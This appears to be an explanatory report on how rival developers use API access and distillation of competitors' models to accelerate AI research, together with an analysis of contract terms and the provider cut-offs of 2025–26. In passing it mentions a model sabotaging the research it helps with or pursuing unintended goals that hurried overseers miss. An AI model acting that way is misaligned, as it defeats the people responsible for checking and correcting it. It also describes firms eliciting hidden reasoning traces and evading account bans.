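# Rival developers using API access and distillation to speed up their own AI research

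## How a customer could use a rival's model to speed up its own AI research

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train large AI models and sell access to them to other businesses. Some of these customers, who sign up openly or under false names, train competing models. They can train their own models on the rival model's answers, which engineers call distillation. They can also have the rival's model write code, grade answers and plan experiments. The commercial dispute is about contracts and copying, but the practice also matters to AI safety because it speeds up the development of more capable AI.

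### AI research automation

AI research automation means AI systems doing a large share of the work of creating better AI systems. Leading developers have already made some progress towards this. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held in July 2025 with staff from some of those companies. The companies were using their own best models, often before release, to help build the next ones. The models seemed to help most with engineering, especially coding. One researcher said that on well-chosen tasks a model did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours.

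METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic in October 2026 and found that the company was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half, reasoning that a company with faster researchers would also have bought them more chips.

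People fear a loop in which a better model does more of the research, the research yields a better model still, and each round takes less time. Toner and colleagues give two reasons why this could be dangerous. First, researchers who hand over more of the work understand less of the results, so they are less likely to notice a fault or a model pursuing unintended goals. Second, everyone else, from executives to legislators, has less time to react to each new ability. Safety work consists largely of people studying new models, and it does not speed up just because model development does.

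Forethought's research note *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) sets the danger point at AI that triples a developer's pace of software progress. If better methods normally halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability every 12 months, tripling the pace would halve it every four months, reducing the requirement to an eighth within a year. The note compares this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, successive generations of OpenAI's models, in one year with no additional computing power, but from a much more capable starting point.

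Whether the loop would take off is unsettled. Some of the workshop's participants expected each gain to feed the next until people were no longer involved. Others thought that further improvements would require more effort than the automated labour could supply, or that the jobs AI could not do would hold back the rest. Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence can settle this in advance, but they found broad agreement that an explosion is possible and worth preparing for. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP.

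### The usual argument: the hazard sits inside the developer

Running such a loop requires a very strong model, the methods for training its successor, the authority to change that successor, and enough chips to test ideas. Discussions of the danger mostly start with a single company that has all of these. METR's essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* contrasts AI with cars and toys, where the main risk is to the buyer and testing before sale makes sense. A powerful model can endanger the public even if its developer only stores it or uses it in-house, because someone may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or the model may sabotage the research it is helping with.

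*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes the case at length. The most advanced systems exist first inside the companies that make them. OpenAI, for example, used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. An internal system may also have resources and permissions that no customer's copy has, such as large computing clusters, the company's code, and permission to alter the next model's training. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes customers as getting their service at arm's length. The Forethought note lists incautious developers, bad actors who steal a developer's model, and misaligned AI at work inside the company as sources of risk, but does not list paying customers.

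More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI said that both companies have models far more powerful than any they sell (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). If so, customers have access only to models well behind the frontier.

Chips matter as well. Tadepalli borrows a simple formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

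software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

Labour here includes work done by AI. If labour increases tenfold while the number of chips stays the same, progress rises about 3.5 times, compared with tenfold if both increase tenfold. The exact exponents matter little to the conclusion that the value of ideas is limited by the capacity to test them, and a subscription to another developer's model does not include the computing cluster needed for those tests.

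On this view, the hazard can arise only through internal use or theft. But Stix and colleagues also expect developers in a winner-takes-all race to restrict competitors' access to their best systems on the open market. Developers would have no reason to do this if customers could gain nothing important from those systems.

### API access and distillation

An API (application programming interface) lets one program use another. With API access to an AI model, the customer's software sends text over the internet to the provider, the company that runs the model, and receives text back. A request and its response are one exchange. The model stays on the provider's computers, so the customer never holds its weights, the very large set of numbers, fixed in training, that make up the model. Anyone who holds the weights can run and modify the model without asking permission.

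In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely do this with their own models. Google, for example, distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash series (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Distillation is unauthorised when a rival uses the same technique on a provider's model against the provider's terms.

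A small invented case shows the mechanics. A rival wants its model to reason better about data, so it sends the request: "A café cut its prices in June and sales rose by a fifth. Did the price cut cause the rise? Explain your reasoning." The response comes back: "Not necessarily. Warmer weather could also explain it. Compare with last June, or with a nearby café that kept its prices." The rival's software stores the two texts as one training record, with the question labelled as the input and the answer as the target. During training the student receives the input and gives a probability to each successive word of the target. The training program then adjusts the student's weights to reduce

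loss = −Σ log p(next word of the target | the input and the target's earlier words)

which simply means making the teacher's words more probable. One record changes almost nothing. A great many of them, on varied questions, change how the student answers questions that appear in none of them.

The valuable part of the answer in that example is the partial justification it includes. Many current models write a reasoning trace, a text produced while working towards the answer, and a student model trained on traces learns the steps as well as the result. Providers therefore often hide or summarise traces, and rivals look for ways round this. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese developer DeepSeek of sending Anthropic's model Claude finished answers and asking it to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to them. Anthropic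 competes with DeepSeek and the other companies it accuses in the cases below, and its evidence is largely its own traffic data, so this report uses the cases to illustrate what a customer can do.

### Five uses of access

A customer can train its own model on the outputs of a rival's model. This gives it good examples of difficult work, which are expensive to have people write but which a strong model can generate by the million. Anthropic says that a competitor can acquire capabilities this way in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them. Toner says more cautiously that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip certain phases of training, but that it is part of a larger process the developer still has to run, and that public information does not show how large the benefit is.

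A rival can also have the teacher grade its model's answers instead of training the model on the teacher's own. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, the attempts are scored, and training strengthens whatever scored well. This takes huge numbers of tasks and scores, and human graders cannot keep up. Toner and colleagues describe AI models judging other models' outputs "at massive scale" across the industry, and an employee of one frontier company who had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand training environments. API access lets a rival use a stronger model than its own for the same work. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) adds that Zhipu, another Chinese developer, had Claude score and filter training data, write tasks and supply solutions. Because a student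 graded this way learns from its own attempts, it can surpass the teacher, at least on problems where checking an answer is easier than finding one.

A rival can also have the model do research and engineering work directly, such as debugging the rival's training software, designing an experiment or proposing a change to the structure of its next model. The rival doesn't have to train on anything the model writes. This use is the closest to AI research automation in the full sense. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude to help build its model-development infrastructure and to advance its research on model architecture, and that SenseTime had Claude launch and monitor training runs. Such requests look much like those of any software firm, which presumably makes them harder to detect than thousands of near-identical prompts.

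A customer can benchmark a rival's model by running the same tests on it and on its own model, then use the results to see where its own falls short and decide what to work on next. This gives the customer information but doesn't transfer any capability between the models. The value of that information is clearest when access is missing. Lohn (2026), testifying to a US congressional commission on China, observed that Anthropic had not made its Mythos model available for testing, and that China would have to steal it to find out what it could do.

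Reselling is the least technical use. A company that makes a programming tool, for example, can pass its users' requests to the provider's model, return the answers and charge for the service while it trains its own model to take over later. This lets the company earn money and keep customers before its own model is good enough. If it saves the traffic, it can also train on real requests paired with strong answers. Reselling is an ordinary business arrangement when done openly and within the provider's terms. Anthropic accuses Moonshot AI and DeepSeek of doing it covertly, by giving Claude's responses to people who thought they were using those companies' own models.

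### What does not cross the API

Toner, who leads CSET and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, told the senators that an intruder could take an AI developer's model and the three inputs that went into it. A customer receives little of the property in these four categories.

| What the developer holds | What it consists of | What API access gives a customer |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Weights, in a file of probably several terabytes | Answers from the model, but no copy of it |
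| Algorithmic secrets | Model designs, training recipes, practical know-how, new research ideas | No direct view of any of them |
| Training data | Trillions of words of text, expert-written examples, ratings of answers, AI-generated text | New text that can stand in for part of it |
| Hardware | Advanced chips and their designs | The provider's chips for the length of a request |

Toner identifies training data as the main place where distillation is relevant. She adds that if a rival could recreate a competitor's training data through distillation, the law might come to treat that as improperly acquiring a trade secret. LawAI, a legal research institute, objects to the phrase "model theft" because the distiller downloads neither weights nor source code, and the model remains a black box to them.

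The items in the other rows leak in other ways. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and extracted details of how it develops its technology. Linwei Ding, who was convicted in January 2026, copied files about Google's AI chips while working there. Algorithmic secrets are especially hard to protect, because a secret may be a single sentence that researchers take with them when they change jobs, but developers do guard them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

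API access also does not give customers a developer's unreleased models. Anthropic says that every distillation campaign it detected between February and September 2026 targeted generally available models, and that it had seen no attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public cannot use.

### A partial exception

A customer can buy useful research labour, judgement and data, at the level of the best model on sale, without breaking into the developer's systems. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that US companies have invested heavily in protecting their weights against hackers and disloyal staff, and that unauthorised distillation gets around those defences. The usual argument is wrong to the extent that customers can buy part of what makes the developer's position hazardous.

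But the customer gets only part of the benefit. That part shrinks when the provider holds back its best models for longer and grows when it releases them promptly. It also depends on whether the customer has the chips to train a student model and test what the rented model proposes. A feedback loop that started this way would still run inside an AI developer, but that developer would be the customer, with its own weights, its own unreleased models and whatever precautions it chooses to take.

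A provider can also revoke access, which it cannot do once a model has been stolen. Closing the account stops the rival from using the model for coding, grading and benchmarking, at least until the rival finds another way in. However, the provider cannot take back the training data the rival has already saved, or a student model trained on that data.

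## Contract terms that forbid building rival models

A provider that wants to keep a rival from using its models relies first on its contract with the customer. Everyone who buys API access accepts standard terms, and those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all restrict building other AI models. xAI and OpenAI restrict what a customer does with a model's outputs. Google and Anthropic restrict any use of the service for certain purposes, so a rival could break their terms without training on any outputs.

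### What each company forbids

xAI, which makes the Grok models, now sells to businesses through a company called SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, or SpaceXSI. Under SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated 27 October 2026, customers may not use outputs "to train any foundation models, large language models, or other artificial intelligence systems" unless their order form allows it. Whether the new system competes with Grok makes no difference. A hospital that used Grok's answers to train a small program for sorting letters would be in breach. An earlier consumer version of xAI's *Terms of Service* did turn on competition, and ruled out using the service or its outputs to develop "models or services that compete with xAI".

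OpenAI's current business agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. The May 2025 text and the edition for US government customers, approved in April 2026, both forbid customers, in the same words, to "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services". There are two exceptions. Customers may build models that classify or organise data, as long as they don't distribute or sell them, and they may fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its paid service. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), for individual users of ChatGPT, have a similar ban and also prohibit extracting outputs automatically.

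The 23 March 2026 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbids customers to "use the Services to develop models that compete with the Services". This clause does not mention outputs. The terms also forbid attempts to reverse engineer, extract or replicate any part of the services. Google has since edited the document, and ConductAtlas recorded changes in June, August and September 2026, rating the first two as low in severity.

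Anthropic has the widest ban of the four. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, in force since 17 June 2025 according to ConductAtlas, customers may not "access the Services to build a competing product or service". This includes training competing models and, without Anthropic's approval, reselling the service. Customers also may not help anyone else do any of this. The ban covers products other than models, so a company that uses Claude to build a rival to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, falls within the literal wording even if it never trains a model.

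Anthropic explains how it interprets the ban on training in a help page, *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*. Customers may train tools for jobs such as summarising, searching or detecting the mood of a text, but not general-purpose chatbots or models for open-ended writing. The page also prohibits "using Outputs as training targets for models", which is hard to reconcile with the uses it permits. For example, a customer who has Claude label 10,000 reviews as positive or negative and trains a classifier on the labels is using outputs as training targets to build a permitted tool.

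### The five uses tested against the clauses

The table applies the clauses to the five uses of access from the previous section and to academic distillation. In every row except the last, the customer is a rival developer with no special permission. "Unclear" means the wording supports either answer.

| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI (SpaceXSI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a competing model on outputs | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
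| Grading a competing model's answers during training | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Debugging the code that trains a competing model | Forbidden | Forbidden, read literally | Forbidden | Probably allowed |
| Benchmarking against the rival's own model | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed, but results are confidential |
| Reselling answers inside a product | Forbidden if the product competes | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
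| Academic distillation of a chat model | Forbidden without permission | Unclear | Unclear | Forbidden |

The contract terms apply to grading in the same way as to training. When a model scores a student model's attempt 7 out of 10, the score is an output, and the rival is using it to train the student even though the student never sees any text the grader wrote.

Debugging is the more important case for AI research automation. Suppose an engineer at a rival company asks a coding agent why a training run keeps failing, and the agent finds the fault and rewrites three lines. This breaches Anthropic's and Google's terms, because the engineer used the service to build a competing model. It also breaches OpenAI's agreement, which defines output as anything the service returns in response to the customer's input. The three lines are therefore output, and the engineer used them to "develop" a competing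 model. The engineer probably hasn't breached xAI's terms, because output used "to train" a model more naturally means training data, though one could argue that it includes a corrected training script.

The same engineer could have the agent repair the company's payroll software without breaking any of the four clauses. Much of an AI developer's work falls between these two examples. A tool for managing computing clusters, for instance, might serve both the training team and paying customers.

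Whether benchmarking breaches these terms depends on how directly the results feed into development. A team that tests a rival's model, finds that its own is worse at chemistry and then buys chemistry data has arguably used the service to develop a competing model. But developers publish comparisons with each other's models whenever they launch a new one, so they can hardly treat every such test as a breach. SpaceXSI classes performance information about its services as confidential, which on its face means customers need permission to publish benchmark results.

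A developer can ban competing models without banning competing products. OpenAI lets customers build its models into their own applications, and its clause on rival models does not stop those applications from competing with ChatGPT. Google and SpaceXSI also let customers offer applications built on their services. These permissions do not extend to reselling bare access. OpenAI, for example, forbids customers to resell their accounts or sell API keys. The ban on training still applies if a customer saves an application's traffic and trains a competing model on it. Anthropic also lets customers power their own products with Claude, but not competing products.

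University researchers get no general exemption. SpaceXSI forbids training on outputs whatever the purpose, and Anthropic's help page rules out general-purpose chatbots. OpenAI's and Google's clauses depend on whether the student model competes, and OpenAI's agreement doesn't define the word. A small model that a university gives away might count as competing with OpenAI, because some people could use it instead of a paid service. In 2023, Stanford researchers trained Alpaca on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model, and gave OpenAI's ban on competing models as one reason for limiting Alpaca to non-commercial use.

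### What a provider can do about a breach

The quickest remedy is closing the account, as Anthropic did to OpenAI in 2025. Anthropic may suspend any customer it reasonably believes is breaking the clause, and accepts no liability for the customer's losses. It can also end any contract with 30 days' notice, without alleging a breach. OpenAI may suspend a customer for a breach, without warning if necessary, but its ordinary agreement gives the customer 30 days to fix a material breach before OpenAI can terminate. SpaceXSI may block particular requests without notice, but must usually allow two business days' grace before suspending the account. Under its agreement for US government customers, OpenAI may suspend the service only if the law requires it or to deal with a security emergency.

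Suing for breach of contract is slower, and how much the provider can recover depends heavily on how it wrote its terms. Suppose a rival spends $200,000 on API access in a year, distils a student model from the outputs, and takes $20 million of profit from the provider. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and cap damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, so Anthropic could recover at most $200,000. OpenAI's May 2025 terms have a similar cap but lift it for wilful misconduct, and they allow claims for lost profits when a customer breaks the restrictions on use. If OpenAI could prove that the rival acted deliberately, it could pursue the full $20 million. SpaceXSI's limits also do not apply to wilful misconduct.

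California law, which governs Anthropic's contracts with customers outside Europe, might not let Anthropic recover more than the damages cap in its own contracts. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury but can limit them for a pure breach of contract. To get more than the cap, Anthropic would therefore need to prove some separate wrong, such as fraud. A rival that had opened accounts under false names would be more exposed to such a claim than one that had signed up openly.

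Anthropic and OpenAI send most disputes to private arbitration, where a ruling sets no precedent for other cases. SpaceXSI sends disputes to the courts of Wichita County, Texas, instead. Anthropic and OpenAI can still ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop the misuse. An injunction might matter more than damages, because Anthropic's terms don't require a customer that loses access to delete its saved outputs or a model trained on them.

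A provider might also claim copyright in the outputs, but it would face two difficulties. First, US copyright protects only works with a human author, as the federal appeals court in Washington confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a case about a picture whose listed author was a machine. Second, the providers' contracts give the outputs to customers. OpenAI assigns all its rights in them, "if any", to the customer, and SpaceXSI does much the same. Anthropic makes the assignment conditional on compliance with its terms, so it could argue that a customer in breach never received the rights, though this would help only if Anthropic had rights to assign.

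Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Providers sell their outputs to the public, and Anthropic and SpaceXSI both class outputs as the customer's confidential information, so it would be awkward for either to call the same text its own secret. A claim over hidden reasoning traces looks more promising, since the provider has tried to withhold them. A claim based on the scale of copying also has some support. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a company had used a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a competitor's website. Anyone could look up a quote by hand, but a federal appeals court held that taking so many could still amount to stealing the database behind them.

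### Henderson and Lemley's argument that the terms are a mirage

Peter Henderson, who works on AI and law at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubt that these clauses would survive a serious challenge. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), they observe that people break such terms all the time. At the time, providers had suspended some accounts, but none had sued for damages or an injunction.

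A licence gives someone permission to do what the law would otherwise forbid, such as copying a novel. Henderson and Lemley argue that copyright largely does not cover model weights or outputs, because machines rather than people produce them. If they are right, a customer needs no permission to copy an output, so the provider has little to license and must rely on the customer's promise in the contract.

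Federal copyright law may override that promise, a problem known as pre-emption. Contract law in the United States is mostly state law, and federal copyright law overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. If federal law leaves machine-written text free to copy, a company arguably cannot use a standard contract to forbid the copying. A federal judge in California reasoned similarly in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), in which X, the social media company, had sued a firm for copying public posts in breach of X's terms. The judge dismissed the claims, partly because X was trying to create a private version of copyright over posts that belonged to its users.

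Henderson and Lemley find that other laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US statute against hacking, give providers only limited help. They expect bans on competition to be even harder to enforce in court than bans on harmful use. They mostly welcome this, because the terms discourage honest research and hold back competitors. They accept that providers would lose a tool against misuse, but would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to prohibit.

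There are good replies to the pre-emption argument. Many courts follow *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), in which a man bought a database of telephone listings under a licence for non-commercial use and then sold the listings online. Copyright didn't protect the listings, but the appeals court enforced the licence, reasoning that copyright binds everyone while a contract binds only those who agree to it. An API customer is more like that buyer than like someone copying public web pages, because it opens an account, accepts the terms and pays. Anthropic's and Google's clauses also forbid more than copying. A rival that has Claude debug its training code is breaking a promise about how it will use a service, which has little to do with copyright.

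The hacking statute may also be more useful once a provider has withdrawn permission. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company broke the statute by continuing to access Facebook's computers after Facebook had told it to stop. A banned rival that returned through new accounts would be in a similar position, though the provider would have to identify it.

However, if a contract is enforceable because it binds only the people who accept it, as in the *ProCD* reasoning, providers cannot enforce it against anyone else. A student might post 100,000 of Claude's answers on a public website, where a rival finds them and trains on them. The student may have broken Anthropic's terms, but a rival with no account never agreed to them. The clauses therefore work best against companies that sign up in their own names, which are also the easiest to cut off without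 a lawsuit.

### The competition-law objection

A supplier that makes its customers promise not to compete with it is restricting trade. That matters more for an AI model than for most products, because customers can use a general-purpose model in nearly any business and the provider can enter nearly any business too. A start-up might build a product on Claude, and two years later Anthropic might launch something similar. The ban would then cover the start-up, even though the contract's wording had not changed. Customers may also struggle to find a supplier without such terms. Anthropic describes restrictions on training with outputs as standard practice across the industry, which makes them look more normal but also leaves rivals with fewer alternatives.

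California law governs the contracts that both Anthropic and OpenAI make with customers outside Europe, and it is unusually strict about non-compete agreements. A state statute voids any contract that restrains someone from engaging in a lawful business. The rule is best known for freeing employees from promises not to join a competitor. For agreements between businesses, the state's Supreme Court adopted a more lenient test in *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020), under which a court asks whether the restriction harms competition more than it helps. The answer would depend on the provider's market power, the breadth of the clause and the alternatives open to the customer.

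Anthropic defends these terms partly as protection against free riding by rivals that train on Claude's outputs, which it describes as "using our infrastructure and investment to build direct competitors". It says other software companies expect the same protection. US competition law also generally lets a company choose its customers. A provider that could not stop distillation would have less reason to pay for expensive training or to release its best models promptly.

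This argument is fairly convincing for distillation, where the rival gains a lasting substitute for some of the provider's work. It is less convincing for debugging, because the rival pays the normal price for engineering help and gets what any other software company would get. A court applying the *Ixchel* test could reasonably uphold the ban on training and reject the wider ban.

Anthropic's second reason for the ban is safety. On its help page, Anthropic warns that a model trained on Claude's outputs won't have Anthropic's safety measures, and that it cannot monitor how anyone uses the model. That is a real concern, but it doesn't explain which models the ban covers. The ban covers a careful developer's weak chatbot because it competes with Anthropic's models, but not a drug company's use of Claude to speed up research on a powerful protein-design model that doesn't compete with them.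 Anthropic's separate usage policy might still restrict the drug company's work.

The clauses protect the providers' commercial position. They apply regardless of how dangerous the new model is, and none of the four mentions AI research automation. Their exceptions are also commercial. SpaceXSI can permit training on Grok's outputs in an order form, and its clause does not require the customer to show that the resulting model will be safe.

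## Anthropic ends access for Windsurf and OpenAI, 2025

A provider can enforce its terms or protect its commercial position by cutting off a customer's access. Anthropic did this twice in the summer of 2025, both times because of OpenAI. In June it withdrew most of its models from Windsurf, a coding-software company that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy, and in July it revoked OpenAI's access. Two similar disputes followed in 2026, both involving xAI and the coding tool Cursor.

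### Windsurf

Windsurf sells a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. Programmers pay Windsurf, which passes their requests to a model of their choice, often Claude. By July 2025 the company had hundreds of thousands of daily users and annualised sales of $82 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coding assistant startup Cognition acquires rival Windsurf* (2025). Windsurf was an Anthropic customer and also competed with Claude Code.

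In early May 2025 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion, though neither company confirmed the deal (*Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*). On 3 June Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, wrote on X that Anthropic was cutting nearly all of Windsurf's direct supply of Claude models with less than five days' notice (Blumberg, 2025, *Anthropic Abruptly Terminates Windsurf's Access to Claude Models*). Windsurf's customers were about to lose Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the version of 3.7 Sonnet that writes out its reasoning before answering. Windsurf had never had a direct supply of the newer Claude Sonnet 4.

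Windsurf could still buy some Claude capacity from other firms, but not enough for all its users, according to its *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), hosted by its later owner, Cognition. It therefore removed the Claude 3.x models from free and trial accounts. Those users could bring their own key, which meant opening an account with Anthropic, pasting its access code into Windsurf and paying Anthropic for every request. Sonnet 4 was available only in this way. A Windsurf executive, Akshat Agarwal, said that users of other products with per-request pricing had reported spending the equivalent of a Windsurf subscription in a couple of hours, according to TechTalks' *Windsurf navigates AI's model-application war with Devin, renewed Anthropic pact* (2025).

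Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave two reasons for cutting Windsurf's access on stage that week, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic's Jared Kaplan on the Future of AI Agents* (2025). He said that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to serve customers who would "sustainably be working with us in the future". When the interviewer pressed him on that phrase, he said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) treats the second reason as the main one. That seems right, since a shortage alone doesn't explain why Anthropic would ration Claude by starting with Windsurf, which had offered to pay for the capacity.

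Kaplan did not accuse Windsurf of breaking its contract or of training on Claude's outputs. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic may also have wanted to keep text written by Claude from OpenAI, which could have trained on it if Windsurf had saved it. But Kaplan never mentioned this, and Anthropic let users bring their own API keys, although that traffic presumably also passed through Windsurf's software.

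The interviewer also asked about Cursor, a larger coding tool whose maker was by then building its own models. Kaplan replied that many companies train models for various purposes and that he expected to work with Cursor for a long time. Anthropic was evidently willing to keep working with a customer that trained its own models, as long as that customer wasn't about to become part of OpenAI.

On 11 July Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf was off, partly because Microsoft's existing agreement with OpenAI would have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's technology. Google instead paid $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to that technology and hired Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and several engineers. Three days later Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bought the rest of the company, and its chief executive promised users "full access to the latest Claude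 models".

By 16 July, about six weeks after Mohan's post, all paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4, though free users still needed their own keys. Agarwal told TechTalks that users had requested direct access more than anything else, but that usage had not dropped much without it. Anthropic probably relented because OpenAI's bid had ended. An objection to competing coding tools in general can't explain the change, since Cognition's products also compete with Claude Code. Anthropic was also bringing new capacity into service that summer, which may have contributed.

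### OpenAI

Anthropic revoked OpenAI's API access on 29 July 2025, and WIRED first reported this on 1 August. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, Anthropic spokesman Christopher Nulty said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using "our coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5". He called this "a direct violation of our terms of service", which forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products.

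WIRED also reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools through the API and was systematically comparing it with OpenAI's own models. The tests covered coding, creative writing, and whether the models responded safely to prompts about child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation.

According to *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025), OpenAI's chief communications officer, Hannah Wong, replied that it was "industry standard" to evaluate other companies' systems to measure progress and improve safety. She called Anthropic's decision disappointing and pointed out that OpenAI had not restricted Anthropic's access in return.

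Anthropic complained about coding, but Wong defended testing and, in her quoted remarks, neither admitted nor denied that OpenAI's engineers wrote software with Claude Code. Crouse conflates the two activities, writing that engineers used Claude Code to test GPT-5 and that OpenAI said it had not used Claude to work on its own code. The quoted remarks from the two companies' spokespeople don't establish either claim.

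Neither Anthropic nor the press reports accused OpenAI of training a model on Claude's answers. The public evidence for the charge that OpenAI used Claude Code is Anthropic's statement about a competitor, which gives no details of how many people used the tool, for how long or on what. If a few engineers had tried it out while working on the ChatGPT website, they would have broken Anthropic's terms but hardly sped up AI research, whereas a team that used it every day to repair GPT-5's training software would have been getting real help with its research.

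If Nulty was right, OpenAI found a rival's coding tool worth using even though it had some of the world's strongest models. The cut-off can't have slowed GPT-5 much, since OpenAI released the model that August.

### The exception for benchmarking and safety evaluation

Anthropic said it would continue to allow API access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations", and it too called this standard industry practice. Crouse reports this as a commitment to OpenAI specifically, but The Decoder notes that Anthropic did not clarify whether OpenAI would still qualify. A spokesman announced the exception during a dispute, and its scope depended on Anthropic's goodwill.

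Such an exception makes sense because rival developers have their own tests and experience of how models go wrong, so they may find faults that the provider has missed. They also learn about their own models. Suppose OpenAI sends 1,000 prompts about self-harm to Claude and to its own model, and Claude handles 990 of them well while OpenAI's model handles 950. OpenAI's safety team can then study the prompts on which only its own model failed.

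But the same procedure also works for commercial purposes. If OpenAI replaced the self-harm prompts with 1,000 programming problems, its product team could use the results to see where it needs to catch up. Anthropic's exception seems to allow this too, since it covers benchmarking in general.

A provider also has trouble telling whether a customer is testing a model or using it for other work. Testing Claude's programming ability requires asking it to write programs, and Anthropic sees much the same request whether the customer scores the result and discards it or copies it into a product. A rival could also save Claude's answers to a safety test and train on them later. The exception therefore relies on trust or on some way of checking what happens to the outputs, and Anthropic announced no such check.

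### xAI loses Claude in Cursor

In January 2026, engineers at Elon Musk's AI company xAI found that Claude had stopped responding in Cursor. xAI co-founder Tony Wu told staff that, according to Cursor, this was "a new policy Anthropic is enforcing for all its major competitors". VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses* reports that the journalist Kylie Robison published his message. Wu expected "a hit on productivity" but thought the loss would push xAI to develop its own coding models, according to Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI's access to its models for coding*.

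Wu's message is unusual evidence because it comes from the customer. Anthropic has commercial reasons to exaggerate how much its rivals depend on Claude, while Wu had little to gain by telling his own staff that they would work more slowly without it. But he gave no figure for the slowdown, and he was also trying to rally them.

The earlier reports concerned engineers who used Claude as a coding assistant. A more serious allegation came in June 2026, when The Information, citing six people involved with the work, reported that xAI had played a long "cat-and-mouse game" to get at Anthropic's technology. According to The Decoder's summary, *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs*, xAI had trained its coding model directly on Claude's outputs for months. After the January cut-off, its engineers continued through personal accounts and Blackbox AI, a service that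 passes requests on to other companies' models.

The six people are anonymous, but they worked on the project and did not speak for the company whose model xAI was copying. If their account is accurate, the cut-off made access less convenient but did not end it.

Even with Claude's outputs, xAI was still trying to catch up with Anthropic in coding. The Decoder describes a company in disarray, with fewer than five people left on the team for the first and largest stage of training. An employee had also accidentally deleted important training data, which set work back two to three weeks. These problems support Toner's caution that distillation is only one part of training a model.

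Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, absorbed xAI in February 2026, and in May Anthropic began renting a large amount of SpaceX's computing capacity. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* called this ironic so soon after the ban. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that month that the company had planned for tenfold growth but had seen closer to eightyfold.

### OpenAI and Cursor, August to December 2026

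On 14 August 2026 SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company behind Cursor. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide new ones before then. OpenAI's contract allowed it to cancel for a limited period after a change of ownership. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms.

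After SpaceX acquired Cursor, OpenAI decided to stop supplying it with models because of what Musk's companies had done before. OpenAI said that Twitter, after Musk bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. In that testimony, Musk said xAI had "partially" used OpenAI's models to train Grok, and he called this industry standard. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of misusing anything, but its worry was reasonable because a company that had admitted to distilling its models now owned a business that sent programmers' requests to them. Cursor had also been offering Grok 4.5, a model built with SpaceX's AI division, since July, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*.

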